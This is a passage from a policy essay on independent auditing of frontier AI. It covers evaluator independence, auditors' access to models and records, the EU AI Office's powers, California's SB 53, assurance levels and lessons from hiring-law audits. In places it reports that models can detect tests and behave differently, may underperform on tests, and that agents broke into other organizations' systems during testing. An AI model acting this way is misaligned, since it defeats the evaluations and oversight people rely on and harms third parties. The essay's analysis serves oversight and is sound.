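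If the state assigned the evaluator and the provider couldn't replace it, an adverse report would no longer carry a 60% chance of losing $5 million, the largest item in the example. Even a modest penalty for suppressing a finding would then be enough to deter it. The advantage would shrink if the provider had an informal say, for instance by complaining to the state until it sent someone more agreeable. Payment matters for the same reason. A compulsory levy would keep the evaluator independent, whereas a fee negotiated by the provider would restore some of the provider's influence.

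Embedding can also compromise an evaluator's impartiality. An evaluator who spends every day at a company will learn things an annual visitor would not, such as which teams are under pressure and which alerts people ignore. But the same evaluator will eat lunch with the staff, come to see problems from the company's point of view, and perhaps want to work there. Duflo and colleagues mention research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more encouraging, because the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed, but those auditors spent about three days a year at each factory.

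The state could limit this familiarity by moving evaluators between companies every year or two and by sending a second evaluator, unannounced, to repeat part of the work. A cooling-off period would also be more useful here than for an ordinary audit firm, because a job is one of the few rewards a provider could still offer an evaluator it can't choose or dismiss.

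## Rights of access to models, records and staff

A provider that can't dismiss its auditor can still withhold information from it. How much an auditor finds out depends on its access, which can range from the chat window every customer uses to the company's internal files and the people who wrote them. Each kind of access can expose some false claims but will miss others.

| What the auditor may use | A false claim it could expose | A false claim it could miss |
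|---|---|---|
| The public product | "The model refuses every request for help with nerve agents." | "The model doesn't know how to make nerve agents." |
| A version without safeguards | "The model doesn't know how to make nerve agents." | "The model did its best on our tests." |
| The model's internals | "The model did its best on our tests." | "We ran those tests before release." |
| Training and test records | "We ran those tests before release." | "No user has got this kind of help from the model." |
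| Deployment logs | "No user has got this kind of help from the model." | "The safety team approved the release." |
| Governance papers | "The safety team approved the release." | "The safety team was free to refuse." |
| Interviews with staff | "The safety team was free to refuse." | "No other team has had an incident", if the interviewees wouldn't know. |

The most intrusive kind of access does not replace the others. An auditor who interviewed the entire staff but never used the model would have to rely on the staff's account of what it does.

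### Asking the model questions

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should at least include queries, because they give concrete evidence about the system being audited. It goes too far in describing the results as guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice, since a provider can send an auditor's queries to a different model, and some models can detect tests and may behave differently during them.

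Queries are also a slow way to find rare failures. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each query, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n independent queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. For that chance to fall to 5%, n must be about 3/p. An auditor therefore needs about 3,000 clean answers to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and three million to be equally confident that it is below one in a million. At one query per second, three million queries take 35 days. Even after passing that test, a model that handles 100 million conversations a day could still fail about 100 times a day.

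Auditors also find it hard to tell from the public product whether a model lacks an ability or has been kept from using it. Providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add software that blocks dangerous answers. Someone who steals the model or gets around these safeguards can use any abilities they hide. To find out what those abilities are, an auditor needs a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the provider has not trained to refuse.

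### Looking inside the model

Even a helpful-only model may do worse on a test than it could. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors need more than queries. (Black-box access means that the auditor sees only a model's outputs, and white-box access means that it can also examine the internals.)

Logits, one kind of internal data, can help auditors find rare failures. A logit is the score a language model gives each possible next word, and it converts into a probability. Suppose a model starts its answer to a dangerous request with a refusal 9,999 times out of 10,000. An auditor who sees only the text would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the exception. With access to the scores, the auditor would notice the one-in-10,000 chance on the first attempt, but would still have to check whether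 the rest of that answer was harmful.

Gradients show how small changes to a model's input or weights would change its output. An auditor who has them can search systematically for a prompt that defeats the safeguards, whereas an outsider would have to guess. An auditor with access to the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. If a model fails a hard test but passes after a little fine-tuning, it probably had most of the ability already. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and they may contain signs that the model has recognized a test. Nobody can yet read a model's intentions reliably from its activations, so an auditor should treat such signs as a reason to investigate further.

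### Records and people

Access to the model does not reveal what the provider did. Test records can show that the provider ran its safety tests too late or on the wrong version of the model. Training data can show that the model was trained on the test questions, in which case a high score may only reflect memory.

Deployment logs let an auditor search for failures that have already happened, which is often quicker than trying to provoke new ones. Governance records include minutes, release approvals and budgets. Brundage and colleagues also propose letting auditors see how a company allocates its computing power. This could expose a company that says it devotes a fifth of its computing power to safety research but devotes only a fiftieth.

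Interviews are useful partly because staff know about records that the auditor would never think to request. An engineer might mention that the team reran a test after a bad result. But how much the auditor learns depends heavily on who picks the interviewees and whether a manager or company lawyer sits in. The law may also leave staff unprotected when they talk to an auditor, as the Illinois Act shows.

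### What outside evaluators get in practice

Since 2024, the case for deeper access has advanced more in published work than in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers increasingly rely on external evaluations before release, but often give evaluators limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments still use public information and publicly available products.

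Providers that grant deeper access typically do so through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The provider can substantially influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish. Contributors to the Brundage report included staff from METR and Apollo Research, two organizations that evaluate frontier models, so the group knows what these contracts are like.

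Control over publication matters as much as access. If a provider can block an unfavorable report, readers face the problem Dye described, since they cannot tell whether the provider blocked a report or nobody evaluated the model. A published evaluation should therefore state what the evaluator received, how much time it had, and whether the provider could have changed or stopped the report.

### The European Code of Practice

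The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the most detailed statement of what access evaluators should get. Providers can sign it as one way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but Meta has not signed.

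The relevant part of the Code covers models with "systemic risk", which means, roughly, risks specific to the most capable models that could do serious harm across the EU. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to have independent external evaluators test these models in addition to their own teams. They also promise those evaluators adequate resources:

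- Access to the model, including as appropriate its activations, gradients, logits and written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- Information such as the model's specifications, relevant training data, test sets and past results.
- Enough time, with at least 20 business days given as appropriate for most risks and methods.
- Enough computing power and engineering support, including help to fix bugs or refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is.

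These terms are much better than a login and a few days to use it, but they would still leave limits on what an evaluator could find by querying the model. Twenty business days is four weeks. An evaluator sending one query every second, day and night, would send about 2.4 million in that time, short of the three million needed to rule out a one-in-a-million failure.

The main weakness of the access provisions in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is that they rely on the terms "adequate" and "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code does not specify what appropriate access means in practice. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which does little to settle disagreements between providers and evaluators over, for example, whether access to gradients is necessary.

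The glossary is more helpful on independence. An "independent external" evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and be free from its control in reaching conclusions, including through contractual safeguards. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one provider would presumably fail this test. It is less clear whether one that gets a tenth of its income from each of several providers would pass.

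One of the two exemptions from outside evaluation applies if the provider searches early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't appoint any. The provider must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. With so few qualified firms, providers could fail to find an evaluator fairly often.

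The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the old one on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, within a negligible margin of error. The exemption also requires that the provider foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm and knows of no differences that would materially increase the risk. This is sensible for small updates, which don't each need a month of outside testing. But the provider makes the comparison from its own evidence. If it wrongly classifies a model as similarly safe, it also avoids the outside evaluation that might have revealed the mistake.

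### The AI Office's powers

The AI Act also gives EU officials a right of access, whether or not a provider has signed the Code. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models.

Under *Article 91* of the Act, the European Commission can demand the technical documentation that the Act requires and any other information necessary for assessing compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify what it wants and set a deadline. It can fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, even if the provider's lawyers wrote it.

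The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

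That phrase left room for argument, most of which the European Commission removed on 20 July 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider may not impose technical constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds so that a provider can't obstruct an evaluation by answering only one question a minute.

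The Commission chooses the experts. It must consider any contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A provider that objects to an expert must give reasons, and the Commission decides. This is close to the arrangement that would remove an auditor's fear of losing a client. However, the experts conduct evaluations only when the Commission orders them, whereas an Illinois auditor will return every year.

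Neither article mentions interviews with staff or visits to a provider's offices. The Commission can send the company written questions, but an engineer is likely to be more candid in conversation than a legal department is in a letter. The AI Office has partly made up for this with a whistleblower tool. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it also launched a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models at the same time.

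The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, compared with $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois. Suppose such a provider could gain $100 million by giving an incomplete answer, and would lose that gain and pay the maximum fine if the Commission found out. Giving the incomplete answer would be unprofitable on average if the chance of discovery were above about 6%, whereas with a $3 million fine the chance would have to be above about 97%.

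### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and so far the Commission has used them mainly to request information, sending its first formal requests on 24 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that these went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes the requests to more than 30 companies as a separate set about copyright, and reports that only selected developers of the most advanced models received the questions about security. Those developers had to explain, among other things, what access they give external evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations. The answers could give officials their first systematic comparison of the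 terms developers give evaluators, which would be worth publishing.

The next requests concerned the incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organizations' systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office sent them after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices since. The Commission knew about some incidents, and the first question asked the two companies whether there were others.

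On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has therefore not yet announced any demand for access to either company's models.

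Some legal experts doubt that the AI Act covers the breaches, because the Act exempts research and the breaches happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the doubters are right, the Commission's powers would be weakest for models that a provider uses only internally, which are also the ones that outsiders can't query.

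The slow start is partly deliberate. In its FAQ, the European Commission says the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and can use formal powers if these are insufficient. Christoph notes that the Commission opened several cases in the first year of its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, but fined nobody that year.

Staffing is a less reassuring explanation. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the safety unit in 2025. A right to the same access as a provider's employees is of little use without enough staff who know what to do with it. An open letter summarized by Uuk complains that the Act's most demanding duties still rest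 on providers' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify them, for instance on test results and computing use.

### California's SB 53

California relies even more on what providers choose to disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that SB 53 leaves frontier companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify what they say. The aim is to learn more about the risks before legislating further.

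California's SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit or give an evaluator a right to examine a model, so officials work mostly from what companies publish and report. The Carnegie group concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and ensure that companies report sufficient information about serious incidents. A state that receives an incident report with little detail has difficulty knowing what to ask next. The embedded evaluators in the proposed ASSURE Act would address this directly, provided the final bill specifies what they may see.

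The Carnegie group defends SB 53 as a first step, and is probably right that a legislature that knows little about a technology should start by collecting information. But that information comes from companies that have their own preferences about the next law.

### Security, secrets and privacy

Providers have three main objections to deep access, and the most serious is security. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards, and every organization that holds a copy gives thieves another target. If the provider and five auditors each have a 1% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is nearly 6%. Small audit firms probably have weaker security than the provider, so the real increase could be larger.

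This is a good argument against giving auditors copies of the weights, but they can use the weights without copies, either at the provider's offices or through a secure connection to its computers. The provider would still control the machines, so it could run a different version of the model, and it could read the auditor's questions and prepare for them next time. Signatories of the Code promise not to store or analyze the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' permission. The Commission can order a provider to switch off any logging that would track the Commission's work.

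Switching off logs also makes it harder for a security team to notice thieves, and it removes evidence that would be useful if the provider later disputed what the auditor did. The auditor should therefore keep its own complete log where the provider cannot access it.

On-site review is also slow. Suppose an auditor may read test transcripts only in a supervised room, for eight hours a day over 20 business days. At five minutes each, one person can read 1,920 transcripts. If one transcript in 1,000 shows a serious failure, there is a 15% chance that the auditor will read none of those. Adding people helps, but letting auditors search all the transcripts with their own software would work better. Many providers would find that harder to accept than supervised reading.

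Another objection is that auditors work for several competing companies and can't forget the trade secrets they learn at each one, such as a training recipe. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets under controlled terms with financial auditors, potential acquirers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems.

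The Commission uses a similar arrangement when a provider it has accused of breaking the AI Act wants to see the evidence, some of which may come from competitors. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the unredacted file but can't show it to the provider. Any of them who takes a job with the provider or a competitor within three years after the investigation must tell the Commission.

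When only part of an audit team can see confidential material, the team is less able to check its own work. If two members out of ten see the training data, the other eight have to accept their account of it, and the lead auditor may sign a conclusion without having seen the evidence. The two can't easily explain a doubt to their colleagues without revealing confidential information. They may also be unable to work on a competitor's audit for some time, which is a problem when so few people are qualified. The audit firm should at least make sure that two people see all the evidence, so that no conclusion depends on one person's judgment.

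User privacy is the objection to sharing deployment logs. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and they didn't agree to let an auditor read those conversations. For many questions, an auditor can run a search on the provider's computers and take away only the totals. If the auditor has to read conversations, the provider can first remove names and other identifying details.

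Removing too many identifying details from conversation records can hide evidence of misuse. A user planning an attack may spread the request over ten conversations that each look harmless, and an auditor can't connect them if the provider has deleted everything that links them. Replacing each user's name with a consistent code lets the auditor connect the conversations without learning who the user is. This doesn't help if a removed detail is itself the warning sign, such as a user's mention of a job at a water treatment plant.

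Brundage and colleagues also mention having an AI model summarize material that is too sensitive to share directly. This protects privacy well, but a summary can omit an important detail without the auditor knowing. The auditor could find out how often this happens by reading a small random sample of the originals under strict conditions.

Redacting the final report affects readers more than the auditor, who has already seen the evidence. Brundage and colleagues would give full reports to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, with summaries or redacted versions for everyone else. Much depends on who makes the redactions. The Illinois Act lets the developer make them. In the Commission's proceedings, a company can mark what it considers secret, but the Commission can overrule it when deciding what the accused provider's outside lawyers may see. An auditor could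 provide a similar check by confirming in the public report that the redactions removed nothing that would change a reader's view of the report's conclusion.

### Requests and searches

These protections mostly affect how an auditor sees material it already knows about, but finding out what material exists can be harder. An auditor with a right to request documents relies on the provider's answer, and a provider that overlooks or conceals a file can say it has nothing more. Employee-level access is much better because the auditor can search the systems directly. Even then, the provider decides which systems to tell the auditor about and can delete files before the search.

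Auditors can roughly estimate how much is missing from a provider's records by comparing them with staff interviews. Suppose the records list 40 runs of a safety test, and engineers describe 20 runs, only 15 of which are in the records. The records are then missing at least five runs. If the records and the engineers' memories were independent samples of all the runs, the records would contain about three quarters (15/20) of the total. That implies about 53 runs, of which 13 are missing from the records and eight appear in neither source.

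An auditor can estimate how much it has missed from the overlap between a provider's records and its staff interviews, much as biologists estimate a fish population from the overlap between two catches. The estimate is reliable only if the two sources are independent, and a provider can influence both. If it deletes its worst runs and the engineers who remember them have left or are afraid to speak, the records and interviews will match, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that it has seen everything.

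## Standards for how an audit is done and reported

Two auditors with the same access can do very different amounts of work and report the same result. Suppose a provider claims that its staff review every misuse alert. One auditor checks 60 alerts and another checks 300. Neither finds an alert that the staff skipped, so both report "no exceptions". With 95% confidence, the check of 60 alerts shows only that staff skip fewer than 5% of alerts, while the check of 300 shows that they skip fewer than 1%. For a provider that gets a million alerts a year, those limits are 50,000 and 10,000 skipped alerts.

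An auditing standard prevents this kind of ambiguity by fixing five things in advance:

- The question. "Do staff review every alert within a day?" is harder to satisfy than "Does the company have a process for reviewing alerts?"
- The evidence. The auditor might need the alert log and the reviewers' notes, and not just a manager's word.
- The sample. The auditor might have to draw 300 alerts at random, without letting the provider choose them.
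- Materiality, which is the size of error that would matter to a reader. If 1% of alerts is material, a sample of 60 is too small.
- The wording of the conclusion. Accountants write that nothing has come to their attention when they have done a limited review, and give a positive opinion only after a full audit.

Without reporting standards, an auditor's effort is a hidden action. If the report must state the sample size and how the auditor drew the sample, a lazy auditor has to do the work, admit to skipping it, or lie. A written lie is much easier to prove than a lack of diligence, provided someone can inspect the working papers. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors register their tests and pass marks before seeing any results, which would make it harder to lower a pass mark later to please a client.

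A standard can also reduce over-reliance by requiring the auditor to state what the audit covered and when its conclusions expire. A hospital has good reason to keep doing its own checks if it reads that the audit covered only weapons and hacking, on a version of the model that the provider has since replaced. This works only if the hospital reads about these limits, so the auditor should state them in the same sentence as the conclusion.

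### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. An assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in its conclusions, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible from, as estimated in January 2026 |
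|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company states about itself | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | That the areas it samples are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving it | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | That its monitoring tools work, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
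| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | That nobody has invented an unknown way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system, mostly by querying several versions of it, and reads a limited set of internal documents. The auditor could discover that the model writes working attack code, but probably not that staff ignore the procedures in the documents.

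An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the provider's tests, reads the records of release decisions, interviews staff in several departments and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. The auditor could catch a provider dropping a bad test run, if that test was in the sample. But suppose the provider has 50 internal systems, one of them dangerous, and the auditor picks ten at random. The chance of picking the dangerous one is 20%, and it falls further if the provider influences the choice.

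At AAL-3, the audit covers everything the company does, and the auditor follows major decisions as the company makes them. The auditor also accounts for the company's computing power, so that a large secret training run would show up as missing computation. Someone other than the company must pay for the audit. AAL-4 is designed for a company that will cheat if it can. It adds unannounced inspections, physical tests of chips, and several audit teams that share no tools or suppliers and so are less likely to share blind spots. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

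The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the provider isn't trying to deceive it. An AAL-2 report is therefore reasonable evidence against carelessness but weak evidence against fraud. Relying parties worried about hidden information would want AAL-3, which nobody could offer when the levels were published.

Existing practice reached AAL-1 at best, so many outside assessments presumably fell short of it. An AAL-1 assessment would not count as an audit under some other professions' standards. The proposal nevertheless recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier AI company and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

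By its very rough estimates, an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for any company large enough to need an audit in Illinois, so cost is a weak reason to stay at AAL-1.

The main obstacles to reaching the top levels were technical and organizational. Tracking all of a company's computing power is difficult, and auditors lacked tools for continuous monitoring and for proving that logs were genuine. Companies would also have to let outsiders, year after year, read internal messages about safety.

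### Have pilots changed this?

No results from a pilot audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4 appear to be public. AVERI, the nonprofit behind the assurance levels, intends to help with pilot audits. Its founder, Brundage, wrote eleven months ago in *The Launch of AVERI* that the goal is "to go from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100". In one early experiment, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic used OpenMined's PySyft software to run an evaluation that protected each side's secrets, but it involved only small systems that were not in commercial use.

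Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavorable.

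That is roughly the access AAL-3 calls for, but access alone would not raise the assurance level. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor can't get anything done with a million documents, just as it can't with none. He thinks that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. If he is right, a team of five might deliver only an AAL-1 audit even if the company opened all its files.

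The White House accord does not require any particular level, so a company could keep its December promise with an AAL-1 audit or something weaker.

### Materiality and expiry

Financial auditors often begin with a rule of thumb for materiality, such as 5% of pre-tax profit, and adjust it. AI auditors have no agreed equivalent, and a single percentage would work badly. Suppose a provider's staff skip 10,000 alerts about spam, each with an expected harm of $10, for a total of $100,000. They also skip one alert about a possible bioweapon, with a one-in-1,000 chance of $1 billion in harm, which is an expected harm of $1 million. Under a standard that tolerated errors in 1% of all alerts, the spam would count as the bigger problem. A better standard would set a threshold for each type of harm and have the auditor examine every alert of the most serious types.

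Deciding when an audit's conclusions should expire is difficult because AI systems change so often. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that a system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today, and that the same input can produce different outputs even without an update. Brundage and colleagues would tie each conclusion to conditions such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it. The conclusion would lapse, or drop to a lower level, if one of these changed materially.

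The timing of checks would also depend on how fast the thing being checked changes. An auditor might review a company's governance once or twice a year, review new models and serious incidents as they arise, and use software to monitor models' behavior continuously.

Nobody has settled how large a change must be to require a new audit. If each update is assessed separately, a provider can easily avoid a new audit, even by accident. For example, if review is required only when an update raises the model's score on a hazardous biology test by at least two percentage points, ten updates of 1.9 points each would raise the score by 19 points without triggering a review. The standard should therefore require each version to be compared with the last one the auditor examined. But a very strict rule could lead a provider to delay a security fix to keep its certificate.

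A similar problem arises when the auditor lets the provider fix faults before the report comes out. Fixing them is good, but if the report then omits them, they have little consequence for the provider, and its internal team may become less careful. The report should list the material faults the auditor found, including those the provider has fixed.

### What there is to audit against

The best-known formal standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews an organization uses to manage its AI. An outside firm can certify that a company meets these requirements. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifying firms, including their competence.

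These standards would help an auditor find out whether anyone is in charge of safety, but they do not limit what a model may do. A company could comply with ISO/IEC 42001 and still release a dangerous model, provided it had carefully assessed the risk, recorded it and had the right executive accept it.

AEF-1, a standard for outside testing from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires evaluators to disclose who they are, what they tested, how the company limited their access and what they may not publish. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes how its members arrange third-party assessments of dangerous capabilities and safeguards "where appropriate", which leaves the companies to decide when to arrange them.

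Governments have also begun work on standards. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, issued best practices for third-party evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects agreement on measurement to make evaluations easier to compare. That would give auditors better evidence, but they would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

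Brundage and colleagues wrote in January that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria existed for auditing frontier AI. Krywko found in September that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit.

### "Generally accepted auditing standards" in Illinois

It is unclear what Illinois legislators meant when they told auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are rules for planning an audit, gathering evidence, documenting the work and writing the opinion. Accountants have separate rules for what the accounts themselves should look like. AI auditors have no equivalent of those separate rules, so in Illinois they will mostly use the Act's list of topics and the developer's own framework.

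The accounting rules on procedure would still be useful. An accountant who can't get enough evidence must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to follow this practice and draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. The Illinois Act does not require an auditor to list the requests a developer refused, but an auditor who followed accounting rules would have to disclose any refusal that seriously limited the audit.

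Accountants must also keep records detailed enough for an experienced colleague who had no part in the audit to understand what they did. An Illinois auditor would find this hard if the developer had forbidden it to take notes or copy documents. The auditor could argue that such restrictions make a proper audit impossible, but the developer could reply that the Act expressly allows them.

A developer might also argue that the phrase means whatever AI auditors generally do. The first few audits would then largely set the standard for the rest. If the first auditors spend three weeks querying a model, that could become the generally accepted practice.

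### New York City's hiring audits

New York City already requires AI audits under loose standards. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must test each tool for race and sex bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary and notify applicants.

The rules for New York City's Local Law 144 specify in detail how to calculate the "impact ratio". If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, their selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 40/50, or 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law's rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

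For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report.

The study does not show that the other employers were breaking the law. An employer needs an audit only if its tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and the employer decides whether the tool does so. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different obligations, depending on how much weight they give its scores. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

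Employers with bad results could hide in the same way as the silent providers in Dye's model, and some apparently did. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. (The study elsewhere gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which would leave about 15 below it.) Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. This may have been rational, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while publishing a ratio of 0.6 could lead to a more expensive discrimination lawsuit.

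In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Many had serious gaps, such as missing data on applicants' race or sex, and they found that missing data could often hide an impact ratio below 0.8. If another 40 applicants in the earlier example did not state their sex, and all 40 were women who did not advance, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 140 and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.57. Gerchick and colleagues also noticed employers and auditors replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address, which erased the public record of earlier results.

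The required statistic can mislead. For tools that score applicants, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, a tool could put equal shares of men and women above the median and still fill the top 5% almost entirely with men.

Enforcement did little to make up for these weaknesses. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city's enforcement agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had a formal workbook for such reviews but did not use it. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the agency. The agency has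 since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

### Platform audits in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. For each legal duty, the auditor gives a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and must explain any failure to reach one. The first reports, published in late 2024, contained both positive and negative conclusions, and auditors gave no conclusion on some duties.

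A withheld conclusion can be useful because it shows where the auditor lacked evidence. The overall opinion is less informative, since one negative conclusion makes it negative. A platform that fails one duty gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 20, so readers need the individual conclusions to compare the two.

Some duties are also much easier to audit than others. An auditor can easily check whether a platform has published a required report. But the largest platforms must "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risk" from their services, including risks to fundamental rights and democratic processes. The Act does not prescribe a method for doing this. An auditor could give a positive conclusion because the platform wrote a risk assessment and managers approved it, without finding out whether the assessment was right.

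In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) feared that traditional audit firms would dominate the field and that their standard procedures would displace more ambitious research methods. They also expected subcontracting and tight timelines to weaken the audits. They made this forecast before the first audit reports came out, based on the law, the firms' advertised services and the firms' submissions to public consultations. The Digital Services Act also provides another check by letting approved researchers request data from platforms and study it with their own methods.

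### Checklists and comparability

Critics of standards worry that auditors will follow a checklist and miss the real risks. AI also changes faster than standards bodies usually work. In August 2026, for example, the research lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be, and give more cautious answers when the user appears to be an AI lab employee. A standard written a year earlier would probably not have told auditors to vary the user's apparent identity, and an auditor who did only what it required would have missed the effect.

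Supporters of standards reply that without them, nobody can compare audits, and companies can shop for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues accept both arguments and recommend lasting general goals, with detailed practices that change as the technology does.

New York's experience supports both sides. The city required a specific statistic, which auditors could calculate correctly while missing how employers used the tool, and it let employers decide whether they needed an audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) suggests that the law was too narrow "to meaningfully change employer behavior". The city could have kept the statistic, since a looser one would not have solved this. It could also have required every employer with a hiring tool to file a report, including those claiming an exemption, and let auditors add tests that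 reflected how each employer used its tool.

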